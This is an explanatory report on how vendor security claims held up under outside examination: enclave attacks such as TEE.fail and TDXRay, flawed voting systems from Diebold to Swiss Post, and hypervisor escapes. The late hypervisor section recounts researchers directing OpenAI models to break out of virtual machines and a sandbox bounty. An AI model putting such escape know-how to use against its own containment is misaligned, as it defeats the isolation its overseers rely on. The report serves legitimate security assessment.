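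Some customers took such statements literally. Several blockchain networks let anyone join with a home computer that passes attestation. One of them, Secret Network, gave every participating machine's enclave a copy of the same master key, which Chuang and colleagues obtained by attacking a single enclave. They also showed that a dishonest operator of BuilderNet, a system that assembles Ethereum transactions worth millions of dollars a month, could trade on other people's orders without detection. These users had relied on the one assumption that the manufacturers warned against in their technical papers. The researchers used test systems or their own machines for the demonstrations, and they report no theft from real users.

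| Case | What it defeated | Reported equipment cost | Products | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEVered (2018) | Secrecy of virtual machines | Software only | AMD SEV | Broken within its claim |
| Foreshadow (2018) | Secrecy of enclaves, and attestation | Software only | Intel SGX | Broken within its claim |
| CacheWarp (2023) | Integrity of memory | Software only | AMD SEV-SNP | Broken within its claim |
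| WireTap (2025) | SGX attestation | About $1,000 | Third-generation Xeon | Bypassed outside its claim |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Secrecy and integrity of enclave memory | Under $50 | Third-generation Xeon | Bypassed outside its claim |
| TEE.fail on Intel (2025) | SGX and TDX attestation | Under $1,000 | Fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon, Xeon 6 | Bypassed outside its claim |
| TEE.fail on AMD (2025) | Secrecy of keys in a virtual machine | Under $1,000 | Zen 5 server processors | Broken within its claim, on AMD's 2021 wording |

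### What patches and new keys restored

Intel designed SGX so that it could recover from a breach. A processor's keys depend partly on the version of its microcode, the low-level instructions that the manufacturer can update. After a flaw such as Foreshadow, Intel issues new microcode, and the updated processor derives new keys that the old version cannot compute. The machine then receives a new attestation key, and customers can refuse machines that have not been updated. *SGX.fail* describes SGX as the only enclave design that offers this kind of recovery.

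Issuing new keys worked against the software attacks, though slowly. In 2022, machines were still passing as trusted months after researchers had disclosed their flaws. New keys also don't protect secrets that an attacker has already copied.

The attacks of 2025 allow no such recovery, because microcode cannot change how the memory hardware encrypts data. Intel says an optional integrity mode on fifth-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors gives additional protection against redirected memory, the method Battering RAM uses. This mode is unlikely to help against TEE.fail, which changes nothing that an integrity check could detect. A factory reset can give a machine a new identity, but anyone who has the machine and the interposer can extract the new key.

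The protection that remains depends on who can reach the hardware. An enclave on an up-to-date server still stops malware, other tenants of the same machine and administrators working remotely from reading a customer's data by ordinary means. To get past it, someone has to carry equipment into the building and attach it to a running server. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, notes that the TEE.fail attack takes about 15 minutes, but that a Google data centre has armed guards, biometric locks and six layers of physical control. Such an attack would need several people and would probably leave traces. The essay also quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on these systems at Google and considers it a mistake to treat the host as an enemy. She sees their purpose as making forced disclosure of customer data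 "technically too expensive."

That promise is more modest than the original and more believable. But the guards help only customers who know that their server is in the guarded data centre, and an ordinary attestation shows that a processor is genuine without showing where it is. The Ritual engineer writes that he could run Google's published firmware in a basement and get an attestation that looks exactly like one from Google's data centre. Microsoft's cloud adds its own signature, which ties the machine to Microsoft. When he wrote in 2026, Google's cloud had no equivalent for TDX or SEV-SNP virtual machines.

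Since the disclosure, several blockchain projects have begun to check where a machine is or to accept only processors they know to be in a secure building. Intel has designed a standard way for server owners to sign a statement that they control their servers, though the tools had not yet shipped when the essay was written. These measures again require some trust in the host, which enclaves were supposed to make unnecessary.

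### Enclaves for AI chips

Companies that run AI models on rented machines have to protect both users' conversations and the model's weights (its learned numbers). Nvidia began selling AI processors with enclave protection in 2023, starting with the H100. In March 2026 it published a design for data centres in which the weights stay encrypted until both the main processor and the AI chip have passed attestation.

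TEE.fail undermined the first half of that check. With a forged report for the main processor, Chuang and colleagues could present a genuine Nvidia attestation from a different computer as if it were their own. They demonstrated this on a chat interface for a language model, which passed every check while running with no protection. The attack worked without a leaked key from the Nvidia chip because the software did not check that the two valid-looking reports came from the same machine.

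Attackers with no access to the hardware also made progress in 2026. Researchers from the University of California San Diego, the German research centre CISPA and Google reconstructed users' prompts word for word from a language model running inside a TDX virtual machine. Their method, TDXRay, observes which parts of memory the model's software accesses as it splits a prompt into pieces, without breaking the encryption. Intel's 2015 slides excluded this kind of observation from what SGX protects against. If the same exclusion applies to TDX, the attack did not break a promise Intel made, but users' prompts are exposed either way. The attacker must control the hypervisor, as a cloud company does by default, and TDX is meant to protect users from whoever has that control.

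StackWarp, disclosed in January 2026, let a malicious hypervisor interfere with programs inside SEV-SNP virtual machines. It affected AMD processors from the first Zen generation to the fifth. In March, the researcher Mark Ermolov announced that he had extracted a root SGX key from Gemini Lake, a family of low-power Intel chips for consumer devices. Intel builds that key into the hardware, so no update can replace it. Nobody has publicly shown the same extraction on Intel's server processors, where the AI workloads run.

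## How did officially approved voting systems stand up to outside examination?

Votes are harder to check afterwards than card payments. A bank customer can spot a false payment on a statement, and the bank can reverse it. Wolchok, Wustrow and colleagues (2012), in *Attacking the Washington, D.C. Internet Voting System*, point out that an election office cannot keep records like that without revealing how people voted. A changed vote may therefore leave no visible trace.

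All the cases below involve flaws that could let somebody change votes. None of the investigators reported an altered result in a real election, although most of them were examining code and equipment, not past elections.

### Diebold and the state of Maryland

After Florida's disputed punch-card count in 2000, many American states bought touchscreen machines that stored votes in memory and produced no paper ballot. Thirty-seven states used voting systems from Diebold, the second-largest vendor. Private laboratories tested the machines against federal guidelines, but nobody published the analyses behind the certificates. Vendors said their systems were secure and that keeping the source code secret made them more secure.

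In 2003 the code for Diebold's AccuVote-TS voting machine appeared on the internet. Kohno, Stubblefield and colleagues (2004), in *Analysis of an Electronic Voting System*, examined a version from April 2002 and judged it "far below even the most minimal security standards." A voter with a homemade smartcard could vote any number of times without leaving a trace in the machine. When the machine sent its results over a phone line, it did not check who was at the other end. One encryption key, written into the program, had not changed since at least 1998. The only sign of code review in the programmers' log was a note about meeting a testing laboratory's rule on how pieces of code should end. If that note is typical, the laboratory was enforcing programming style while serious security flaws remained.

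Diebold's *Technical Response To The Johns Hopkins Study* (2003) appeared two days after the first version of the paper. The company objected that the researchers had run old software on an ordinary computer with an internet connection, which the real machines did not have. It also argued, as election officials still do, that the machine is only one part of an election. Anyone planting malicious code, it said, would need help from programmers, quality-control staff, the testing laboratory, observers from several parties and poll workers.

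That argument does not apply to the homemade card, which a single dishonest voter could use. Diebold responded that making such a card would be difficult because the data it required changed from one election to the next.

Maryland was about to install the machines statewide, and its governor, Robert Ehrlich, ordered the contractor SAIC to examine them. On September 24, 2003, the state announced a "positive independent review" and went ahead. The announcement, reproduced in Scoop's *Diebold Moves Forward with Maryland Installation* (2003), quotes SAIC as accepting that many of the academics' statements were technically correct, but finding that Maryland's procedures reduced or eliminated many of the vulnerabilities. It leaves out SAIC's conclusion that the system was at high risk even with those procedures. According to Princeton CITP's *Diebold Voting Machines "At High Risk of Compromise"*,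 SAIC rated the system "as implemented in policy, procedure, and technology," and counted 328 weaknesses, 26 of them critical.

Four months later another contractor, RABA, staged a mock election for Maryland, and its testers used modified cards to vote more than once. Kohno and colleagues report that the reviews by SAIC, RABA and a firm working for Ohio all supported their findings. Many of the flaws were still present in recent versions, including the machines Maryland had just bought, so the objection about old software does not hold. Diebold had specifically defended the cards, so this case counts as "broken within its claim."

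The Maryland State Board of Elections later claimed in *Voting System Security* that the many studies of its system had made it "the most secure voting system in the country." Studying a machine does not by itself make it safer, but the board also says it carried out all of SAIC's recommendations. In 2006, researchers at Princeton examined the same model and again found serious problems. Diebold replied that every voter who used it "should feel secure." The researchers answered on the blog Freedom to Tinker that all five independent analyses they knew of had found serious problems.

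### California tests its certified machines again

In 2007 California's secretary of state, Debra Bowen, ordered a "top-to-bottom" review of voting systems that the state had already certified. Vendors were expected to pay most of the estimated $1.8 million cost (electionline, 2007). Matthew Bishop and David Wagner, computer scientists at the University of California, led the review.

Eight systems were due for review, but the vendors kept four out by saying that no county would use them after the end of the year. The vendor of a fifth, used only in Los Angeles County, did not submit it in time, and California Secretary of State Debra Bowen withdrew its approval. That left systems from Diebold, Hart InterCivic and Sequoia. For each, one team read the documentation, another read the source code, and a "red team" attacked the equipment. Bowen published their reports, along with one on access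 for disabled voters.

The red teams compromised all three systems. *Overview of Red Team Reports* (Bishop, 2007) explains that the teams made no allowance for locks, seals or other procedures that a county might use. The tests therefore measured only the technology, and an attack that succeeded in the laboratory might not have worked in a polling station.

The source-code teams had a different handicap, a shortage of time. The team that reviewed Sequoia's system had about six weeks for more than 800,000 lines of code (Blaze, Cordero and colleagues, 2007, *Source Code Review of the Sequoia Voting System*). They read the parts most likely to matter and warned that they could easily have missed a deliberately hidden back door. Even so, they found that every mechanism for sending results or updating software lacked reliable protection against tampering, and that the cryptography was easy to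 get around in every case they examined. Nearly all the secret keys were permanently built into the equipment and were apparently the same everywhere, so someone with access to a Sequoia machine in another state could have extracted the keys that protected elections in California.

The other two systems, Diebold's and Hart's, did little better. In *California source code study results*, Rubin (2007) quotes the reviewers' conclusion that Diebold's technical controls "do not provide sufficient security to guarantee a trustworthy election." The team that reviewed Hart's system warned that attackers could make many of the attacks it described extremely hard to detect and correct. Rubin, who had worked on the 2003 Diebold analysis, thought the reports should end the use of the machines in public elections.

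Government Technology's *California Decertifies Voting Machines, Conditions Applied for Use* reports that on August 3, 2007, Bowen withdrew approval from all three systems and immediately approved them again with conditions. Counties could use Diebold and Sequoia touchscreens for early voting, but on election day they could have only one per polling place, for disabled voters. They had to count every vote cast on those touchscreens by hand. Hart's touchscreens and all three vendors' paper-ballot scanners could stay in general use, with tighter security and more auditing. Bowen also banned modems and wireless connections.

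She could be strict because at least two-thirds of Californian voters had used paper ballots in the previous election. She blamed "a federal certification process that hasn't done an adequate job" for the machines the rest had used. Counties had bought them under pressure from a federal law, trusting that someone had tested them properly.

Bowen's criticism is fair as far as the technology goes. Counties had been assured through certification that the machines were fit to protect an election, but university teams broke into all three systems within two months. The verdict is again "broken within its claim", though nobody tested the counties' procedures. Blaze and colleagues were concerned about those too, because many of Sequoia's locks, seals and working rules seemed to be designed on the assumption that the software was much more secure than it was. If the people who design the software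 and the people who design the procedures each rely on the other's work, an election has less protection than either group believes.

### Washington's public test

In 2010 the Washington, D.C. elections board planned to let overseas voters return their November ballots through a website it had built. The developers published the code, and the board opened a mock election that anyone could try to break into. The test was due to end three days before real voters could start using the site.

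Wolchok and colleagues at the University of Michigan exploited a small oversight in one line of code and had almost complete control of the election server within 48 hours. They changed every vote and could see how nearly everyone had voted. They also found that the server held a 937-page file of letters to real voters, containing the login details for the actual election.

As a deliberate clue, the team made the page that thanked people for voting play the university's fight song. Officials did not notice the intrusion for nearly two business days. Their intrusion detector could not read the encrypted traffic that carried the attack, and they found out only after somebody on a mailing list asked what the tune was. They ended the test after four days, five days ahead of schedule, and dropped the plan to accept ballots online that November. The case gets no verdict because the board was still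 testing the system and no voter had yet relied on it.

The episode also shows how easily a weak system can pass a public test. The server's logs recorded only a few attempts by other testers, all simple and unsuccessful. The board had announced the start date only three days in advance and had not made clear what legal protection testers would have, which may explain why so few took part. If the Michigan team had not taken part, officials might well have told voters that the system had withstood public attack for four or even nine days.

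### The Swiss count that could be false and still pass

Swiss cantons had been running online voting trials for well over a decade when Swiss Post, the national postal service, prepared a new system with the Spanish company Scytl. Its main selling point was that nobody had to trust the computers, because anyone could check from published evidence that the system had counted the votes correctly. This property is called universal verifiability. Scytl specifically claimed "complete verifiability", which gives the same guarantee as long as at least one of the server-side components follows the protocol. The system was advancing through certification when outside experts got to see the code.

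The system passes encrypted votes through a series of servers, each of which shuffles them and encrypts them again so that nobody can match a vote to the person who cast it. A dishonest server could replace votes during this step, so each server must supply a mathematical proof that the votes coming out are the same as those that went in, without revealing how it shuffled them.

To produce such a proof, a server has to commit to certain numbers in advance, a bit like putting them in a sealed envelope. It can open the envelope later but must not be able to change what is inside. In a toy version, the server commits to a number *a* by choosing a random number *r* and publishing *r* + 5*a*. If it publishes 17, it can later claim either that *a* was 1 and *r* was 12 or that *a* was 2 and *r* was 7, so it hasn't committed to a single value of *a*. The real scheme prevents this by using a multiplier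 that nobody knows. Other people can still check the numbers the server reveals, but without the multiplier nobody can find a second set that fits.

Lewis, Pereira and Teague reported in *Ceci n'est pas une preuve* (March 2019) that each server in the Swiss system generated these secret multipliers itself. The software was supposed to delete them, but nobody could check that it had. A server that kept them could change votes and then supply a proof that passed every test. The researchers published two false proofs so that others could run the check themselves. One method of forging a proof required extra information about individual votes, for instance from malware on voters' computers. The other did not, but it limited which candidates the server could favour.

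Auditors could not have caught a false proof by checking more carefully, because it looked exactly like a true one. Scytl's formal proof of the system's security assumed that the shuffling step was sound. Lewis and colleagues saw nothing to suggest that anyone had planted the flaw, and thought it looked like the work of well-meaning programmers who did not fully understand the method.

Swiss Post had opened a public intrusion test on February 25, but Lewis and colleagues did not enrol and worked from a copy of the code in an unofficial repository. Two other experts, Thomas Haines in Norway and Rolf Haenni in Bern, found the same flaw independently. So specialists could find it without special access, and the certifiers could have hired such specialists before the code became public.

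The Swiss Federal Chancellery, which oversees voting, announced the discovery on March 12. Its *Media releases* say the flaw did not affect the older system that four cantons were already using. Later that month the same researchers found another flaw in the new system, which would have let someone invalidate votes without the mathematical check revealing it, according to Swissinfo's *Additional flaw found in Swiss Post e-voting system*.

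The older system then turned out to be flawed too. It was meant to let voters confirm that their votes had arrived unchanged, by comparing codes on the screen with codes on a sheet sent by post. Swissinfo reports that the flaw was in this protection, and that the Chancellery had no indication that anyone had manipulated votes in earlier ballots. On March 29 the Chancellery announced that the system would not be available for the May vote and that it would review how it licensed and certified online voting.

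Both systems count as broken because they failed to provide security they claimed. Real voters had relied on the older one since 2016, while the public examination stopped the new one before any canton used it.

The new rules made outside examination a condition of use. Since July 2021 the Swiss Federal Chancellery has paid independent experts to examine the cryptography, the software and how Swiss Post and the cantons run the system, and to try to break in. Cantons must also offer a permanent reward for reporting flaws. While the system was still out of service, early reviewers found more faults, including a failure to check which party had signed a message. The revised regulations took effect on July 1, 2022, according to Swiss Post's *Online voting and elections*. Swissinfo reports that three cantons first used the new system in June 2023.

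As of 2026, the Swiss Federal Chancellery lists six cantons in the trials, which are still open to only a limited part of the electorate. Most of the early users were citizens living abroad, but the Swiss government reported that Thurgau also planned to offer online voting to residents of some communes from March 2026. The Chancellery published further examination reports in January and May 2026.

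After about a dozen votes, Swiss Post's *Digital democracy* says experience has confirmed that the system is "secure, stable and user-friendly." A dozen smooth votes are good evidence that it is stable and user-friendly, but weaker evidence that it is secure, because an election on the 2019 design could have run just as smoothly and produced a false count. The repeated examinations are better grounds for confidence in its security.

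### Dominion's ballot-marking machines

Voters mark their choices on the ImageCast X, a touchscreen made by Dominion Voting Systems. In most set-ups it prints a paper ballot for a scanner to count, though it can also record votes electronically. J. Alex Halderman, one of the Michigan team that broke into the Washington pilot, and Drew Springall of Auburn University reported flaws in the machine to CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. On June 3, 2022, CISA published an advisory on nine of them.

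According to CISA's *Vulnerabilities Affecting Dominion Voting Systems ImageCast X* (2022), the machine did not properly check that new software came from the manufacturer. The machine also verified its own software, so malicious software could disguise itself. Another flaw could let malicious code spread from a county's central election computer to its voting machines. To use the flaws, an attacker needed physical access to a machine, access to the central computer, or the ability to change files before officials loaded them.

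CISA wrote that it had "no evidence that these vulnerabilities have been exploited in any elections." That included the 2020 election, about which false claims of fraud were widespread (CBS News, 2022). *Federal review says Dominion software flaws haven't been exploited in elections* reported that CISA tried to head off more such claims by posting a notice that a vulnerability "is not evidence that the vulnerability has been exploited".

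CISA was right to insist on this, but its statement does not show that nobody had used the flaws. The advisory does not describe any search for signs of an attack, and some of the flaws would have helped an attacker hide those signs. Anyone who claims that the flaws changed a result needs separate evidence, such as paper ballots that disagree with the count.

About a dozen states used the affected machines. CyberScoop reports that Dominion insisted its equipment was safe, a claim too vague to judge true or false. Dominion also told CISA that later software versions had fixed the flaws.

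| System | Outside finding | Verdict | Altered result in a real election |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diebold AccuVote-TS (2003–04) | Voters could vote repeatedly | Broken within its claim | None reported |
| Diebold, Hart and Sequoia systems in California (2007) | Red teams compromised all three | Broken within its claim, with procedures untested | None reported |
| Washington pilot (2010) | Attackers changed every vote in a mock election | None, because the test came before use | Not used to return real ballots |
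| New Swiss Post system (2019) | A false count could pass the check | Broken within its claim | Not yet in use |
| Older Swiss Post system (2019) | Flaw in voters' check on their own votes | Broken within its claim | No indication, according to the Chancellery |
| Dominion ImageCast X (2022) | Nine flaws, most of which could help an attacker install malicious code or gain extra privileges | None, because the claim was too vague | No evidence, according to CISA |

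### Can audits and custody rules make up for a flawed machine?

Officials in Maryland, California and Washington have all argued in some form that an election can be sound even if its voting machines are flawed. They say custody rules keep attackers away by requiring officials to seal each machine, record who handles it and never connect it to the internet. If an attacker gets through anyway, an audit should show that the count is wrong.

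The case for trusting election results is strongest where voters use paper ballots. Verified Voting's *New advisory identifies vulnerabilities in voting software* (2022) argues that paper ballots let voters check their votes for themselves, whatever the software does. Auditors can then compare a random sample of the ballots with the machine's records.

Suppose malicious software has miscounted 2% of the ballots in a large election. If auditors draw 150 ballots at random and compare each with the machine's record of it, the chance that they find no errors is 0.98<sup>150</sup>, or about 5%. A risk-limiting audit builds on this idea. Auditors keep sampling until they have strong evidence that the reported winner won, and if they never get it, they count all the ballots by hand. Officials set in advance the largest acceptable chance that a wrong result will survive the audit, a kind of figure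 that security certificates lack. California tested the method in several counties from 2011 to 2013, according to the California Secretary of State's *Post-Election Risk-Limiting Audit Pilot Program 2011-2013*.

That number holds only if the paper recorded voters' choices correctly and nobody has tampered with it since. Some ImageCast X ballots carry printed names for the voter to read and a barcode for the scanner to count. CISA warned that an attacker could make the barcode differ from the names, and told officials to audit the names. But if the machine also prints the wrong name, only the voter can catch the error, so CISA asked officials to encourage voters to read their printouts. The hand counts that Bowen ordered for Sequoia's touchscreens have the same weakness, because Blaze and colleagues had found that tampered software could falsify the paper record too.

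The argument is much weaker without paper records. Maryland's election board listed among its safeguards that each machine stored votes in two places. A second copy helps if a memory card fails, but malicious software would write the same false vote to both. That left custody rules as almost the only protection, and they could not stop an ordinary voter from using a homemade card.

Online voting in Switzerland has no paper ballots to recount, so a mathematical check has to serve as the audit. The flaw that Lewis and colleagues found disabled that check, which was supposed to detect tampering by the server.

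## How reliably have hypervisors kept programs apart?

Unlike an election system, which faces hostile users on a few days a year, a hypervisor in a public cloud constantly runs strangers' programs side by side. Anyone who wants to attack it from the inside can rent a virtual machine.

The physical computer under a hypervisor is called the host, and the virtual computers on it are called guests. In *Virtualisation security and the Intel privilege model*, Ormandy and Tinnes say that guests should ideally behave like separate physical machines, a requirement they trace to a 1974 paper by Popek and Goldberg. A guest must not get into the host or another guest, but an ordinary guest, unlike an encrypted one, has no protection against the host.

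Breaking out of a guest into the host is called an escape. Escapes are serious because an attacker who controls the host can usually reach every other guest on it.

### Why people expected hypervisors to be safer

The older way to keep programs apart is to rely on the operating system. Its core, the kernel, controls the hardware and handles every program's requests for files, memory and network connections. Each kind of request runs code that may contain a flaw. *Poacher Turned Gamekeeper* (Wojtczuk, 2014), a paper on eight years of breaking hypervisors, called the Windows kernel a vast attack surface, with about 400 kinds of request.

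Containers, a popular and lightweight way to package programs, don't solve this problem. Each container looks like a separate system from the inside, but containers on the same host share its kernel, so one kernel flaw can expose them all. After researchers disclosed a Linux kernel flaw called Copy Fail in 2026, E2B's *Not affected by Copy Fail* urged customers of container-based services to ask whether one customer could have written into another's cached files. The question was fair, although E2B sells a competing product based on virtual machines.

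A virtual machine has its own kernel and deals with the host mostly through imitation hardware, such as a virtual disk or network card, which gives an attacker fewer places to probe. Bonzini (2014), in *The security state of KVM*, added that hypervisors are "typically small pieces of software" and that, ideally, it is very hard for a compromised guest to damage its neighbours. KVM is the hypervisor built into Linux. According to Wilhelm (2021), a researcher at Google's Project Zero, almost all large cloud and hosting providers other than Microsoft's Azure run on it.

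As early as 2007, the blog post *Breachable virtual machines?* described virtualisation products as "just large heaps of code". The blogger had long suspected that nobody had escaped from a virtual machine only because nobody had tried. Bonzini and the blogger could both be right. The hypervisor itself may be small, but it needs software that imitates hardware and, in KVM's case, a whole Linux kernel around it, and a flaw in any of these can let a guest escape.

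### Escapes up to 2025

The blogger was reacting to a 2007 paper by Tavis Ormandy of Google, *An Empirical Study into the Security Exposure to Hosts of Hostile Virtualized Environments*. Ormandy found strong indications that programs could break out of virtual machines. The study gets no verdict of its own because it examined virtual machine software generally, not one maker's dated claim.

The first escape to become widely known was VENOM, which the security company CrowdStrike disclosed on May 13, 2015. CrowdStrike's *VENOM Vulnerability Details* explains that the flaw could let malicious code in a guest run on the host. It was in the virtual floppy disk drive of QEMU, a program that supplies imitation hardware to the hypervisors KVM and Xen. Few cloud customers probably wanted a floppy drive in 2015, but QEMU still included the code for one. Help Net Security's *11-year-old VM escape bug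 opens host machines to compromise* dates the flaw to 2004, when QEMU's developers first added the drive. VMware's and Microsoft's hypervisors did not have the flaw, and nobody had seen it used in a real attack.

Some cloud companies had a second line of defence. DigitalOcean's *Update on CVE-2015-3456, aka the VENOM Security Vulnerability* (2015) told customers that servers on the latest version of its system confined QEMU so tightly that an attacker could not have reached the host or other customers. Servers on older versions evidently lacked this protection.

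VENOM counts as a case of a product broken within its claim. Hypervisor makers rarely publish a threat model as exact as a Common Criteria security target, but hypervisors are meant to keep guests from escaping. The QEMU and Xen projects issued fixes and did not argue, as Intel and AMD did about physical attacks, that the attack fell outside their promise.

In 2021 Wilhelm published what he believed was the first account of an escape that relied on a flaw in KVM alone, with none in QEMU or similar software. He had found the flaw about five months after it became exploitable and thought most KVM systems in use were not affected. The verdict is the same as for VENOM, though far fewer people were at risk.

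VMware's ESXi, which many companies run on their own servers, lasted longer in public. At the hacking contest Pwn2Own, researchers win cash for defeating products with flaws unknown to their makers. In May 2025, Nguyen Hoang Thach of the Singapore team STARLabs won $150,000 for defeating ESXi. Zero Day Initiative's *Pwn2Own Berlin 2025* (2025) called this "a first in Pwn2Own history". The next day, Zero Day Initiative reported a second success against ESXi, which earned $112,500 because one of its two flaws duplicated an earlier entry. It also reported an $80,000 prize for breaking VMware's desktop product, Workstation.

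Thach successfully attacked ESXi again a year later. *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (Childs, 2026) reports that this entry also ran code across the boundary between tenants (separate customers on one host) and earned $200,000. Another competitor at the contest could not get an ESXi attack to work in the time allowed.

On March 4, 2025, Broadcom's *VMSA-2025-0004* (2025) disclosed three flaws in VMware products, with severity scores of up to 9.3 out of 10. Broadcom, which owns VMware, had information suggesting that attackers had already used all three. Microsoft's threat intelligence team had reported them. The ESXi hypervisor had all three flaws, and the desktop products, Workstation and Fusion, had some of them. To get out to the host, an attacker first needed administrator rights inside a guest virtual machine.

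Broadcom gave no details of the attacks, but some came out later. The security company Huntress investigated a December 2025 intrusion in which the attackers used exploits (ready-made attack programs) for ESXi. SecurityWeek's *Exploit for VMware Zero-Day Flaws Likely Built a Year Before Public Disclosure* describes it as probably a ransomware attack. In February 2026, Paganini reported in *CVE-2025-22225 in VMware ESXi now used in active ransomware attacks* that CISA had confirmed ransomware groups were using one of the three flaws.

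The VMware attacks are therefore the clearest failure in this group, because they broke the isolation VMware claimed to provide and had real victims. Broadcom shares responsibility for the later attacks with operators who had not installed its fix, which had been available for most of a year.

### What a bounty price measures

Software companies pay bounties to people who report flaws privately, but a large bounty does not necessarily mean that the software is secure. A $150,000 reward for an escape from ESXi, for example, does not by itself show that such escapes are very hard to find.

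A payout shows that at least one team thought the money and the reputation from winning were worth the work. So the work probably did not cost much more than the prize, and a well-funded attacker could have paid for it too.

An unclaimed prize is much weaker evidence. Huntress' *The Great VM Escape* reports signs that somebody, probably a well-resourced developer in a Chinese-speaking region, built the tools used in December 2025 more than a year before Broadcom's disclosure. If so, that developer could escape ESXi by early 2024, over a year before anyone exploited it at Pwn2Own. People who can make more money by using a flaw have no reason to enter a contest, and their absence makes the product look more secure than it is.

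The size of a reward can also become a very poor guide to the effort an attack takes, even within months. In August 2026 XBOW, a company that finds flaws with AI, built an attack on Google's Chrome browser that won a $250,000 reward under rules Google had introduced only in April. Dolan-Gavitt (2026), in *Zero to Calc in Six Days*, estimates that before language models an attack of this kind would have taken four people six to nine months. At that pace the reward would come to roughly $7,000 to $10,000 per person per month, which is modest pay for such rare skills. XBOW's first submission took two months and the winning one took six days. Chrome is a browser, so these figures do not carry over directly to hypervisors.

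### Flaws found with AI in 2026

In a similar test the same month, Artem Dinaburg of the security firm Trail of Bits told GPT-5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model for security work, to break out of a virtual machine on his own Linux computer, which used the hypervisor software KVM and QEMU. *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (Dinaburg, 2026) reports three escapes.

The first attempt relied on a KVM flaw made public a few weeks earlier, and froze the host instead of escaping cleanly. Dinaburg is sure a little more work would have fixed that. He then installed every update his version of Linux offered, but the model got out again by combining two flaws whose fixes had not reached that version. For the third round, he built the newest QEMU from source with only the features he needed. The model worked for about 12 hours, gave up on several approaches, and then escaped using three previously unreported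 flaws and one that already had a fix.

The computer ran an older release of Debian Linux, and Dinaburg had switched off its protections against processor flaws, so it was an easier target than a cloud company's machines would be. In the first two rounds, fixes existed but were not installed, so those rounds count as "not deployed as assured". The third round was a break within the claim. It is the most worrying of the three, because updates cannot protect anyone against flaws that only the attacker knows about.

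One response is to strip down the hypervisor. Firecracker, an open-source program that runs small virtual machines on top of KVM, imitates only five devices, and its website advertises "security by minimalism". Amazon uses Firecracker for Lambda, a service that runs more than 15 trillion functions a month. InfoQ's *Repeated VM Escapes By GPT-5.6-Cyber Based Agents* (2026), a report on the tests with OpenAI's model, concludes that Firecracker "provided some containment" but vulnerabilities remained.

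A harder test came from Vercel, a cloud company that uses Firecracker to run untrusted code, including code from AI agents. On August 18, 2026, Vercel (2026) offered up to $50,000 per report, from a pool of $1 million, to anyone who could escape its sandbox within two weeks. The accompanying assurance was unusually clear. Vercel assumed that customers' code was fully hostile and had complete control of the guest, and it named the virtual machine as the security boundary. It did not regard the container inside the virtual machine as a boundary and paid nothing for escapes from it. Vercel's chief technology officer had already used an AI model without safeguards to attack the sandbox, and the model had failed to escape.

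The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) reports that Paulos Yibelo of the firm pwn.ai read the memory of Vercel's live hosts, about 32 bytes at a time. On his own machines, set up to match Vercel's, he also took full control of the host. His team used GPT-5.6 Sol, a general OpenAI model, as its main reasoning engine, while people directed the work and checked the results. Vercel said that no report in the challenge showed anyone reading a customer's files or secrets. Firerun's *Vercel Confirms a KVM Zero-Day Found by Its Sandbox Bounty* (2026) repeats a press report that Yibelo received the full $50,000.

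Vercel's chief executive first described this as a flaw in KVM. According to the later account, the flaw was in the Linux kernel's networking code, which the host runs for everyone. Firecracker's short list of devices could not protect against such a flaw, and pwn.ai found nothing wrong with Vercel's configuration. The breach still contradicted Vercel's claim, because the boundary it had promised customers included the host's kernel.

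AI also found a flaw called Vghost in October. It let a guest take over the QEMU program on the host in certain set-ups, according to The Hacker News' *AI-Found Linux Kernel Flaw Gives Local Users Root* (2026). The verdict for those set-ups is again "broken within its claim".

Minimalism worked better against two other KVM flaws that year. GPT-5.6-Cyber used the older one, Januscape, in Dinaburg's first round. It had been in KVM for 16 years when researchers disclosed it in July, according to University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Cybersecurity Announcement*. University of Michigan's *Januscape Linux flaw* warned that an attacker could take over every guest on a host, but only if the host offered nested virtualisation, which lets a guest run its own virtual machines. The second flaw, made public in November, required the same feature and an AMD processor. Many of the cloud providers its finders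 surveyed were safe because they had never enabled nested virtualisation on AMD machines.

| Case | What an attacker could do | Known use in real attacks | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| VENOM (2015) | Run code on the host | None | Broken within its claim |
| KVM flaw (2021) | Escape to the host | None reported | Broken within its claim |
| VMware flaws (March 2025) | Escape to the host | Yes, including ransomware | Broken within its claim |
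| ESXi at Pwn2Own (2025, 2026) | Defeat ESXi, in 2026 across tenants | Contest entries | Broken within its claim |
| Januscape (July 2026) | Take over or crash the host | None | Broken within its claim |
| Dinaburg's tests (August 2026) | Escape to the host, after a crash in the first round | Test only | Not deployed as assured twice, then broken within its claim |
| PwnEscape (October 2026) | Read host memory; take over the host in the lab | None | Broken within its claim |
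| KVM flaw on AMD (November 2026) | Read host memory; change it in the lab | None | Broken within its claim |

### Has anyone crossed from one cloud customer to another?

No criminal is publicly known to have broken through a major cloud provider's hypervisor to steal from another customer. The VMware attacks of 2025 were different because VMware's hypervisor, ESXi, mostly runs inside companies, and the intruders Huntress studied had first broken into the victim's own network.

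Researchers have come close to breaking the separation between programs that hypervisors enforce. In 2018 Intel disclosed L1TF, a processor flaw from the same family as Foreshadow. DigitalOcean told customers in *A message about L1TF* that an attacker could in theory read another customer's memory, but could not choose whose.

Oren Yomtov of Terra Security demonstrated the November 2026 KVM flaw on a commercial cloud. From inside a virtual machine he rented from DigitalOcean, he could read about 127 GB of the host's memory, which on a shared server can include the memory of other customers' machines. The Hacker News' *Linux KVM Flaw CVE-2026-99312 Lets Guest VMs Access Host Memory* (2026) traces the flaw to a 2022 security fix that closed one hole in KVM and opened another. Yomtov did not try to change anything on DigitalOcean's host, but he succeeded in changing the host on his own server,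 which had no other customers. KVM's maintainers merged a fix 12 days after they heard of the problem.

Experts disagreed about how serious the flaw was. The Linux kernel team scored it 8.8 out of 10, while Red Hat, which sells a version of Linux, gave it a preliminary 5.6 and treated it as a way to crash machines. DigitalOcean, whose memory Yomtov had read, called it critical.

Nobody has reported an attack that used this flaw, but there is no guidance on how to detect one afterward. A cloud customer cannot see an escape, and a provider that noticed one would have little to gain by announcing it. Large-scale theft would probably have been discovered anyway, because stolen data tends to turn up in extortion demands or for sale, but a few careful thefts by an intelligence service might never be noticed.

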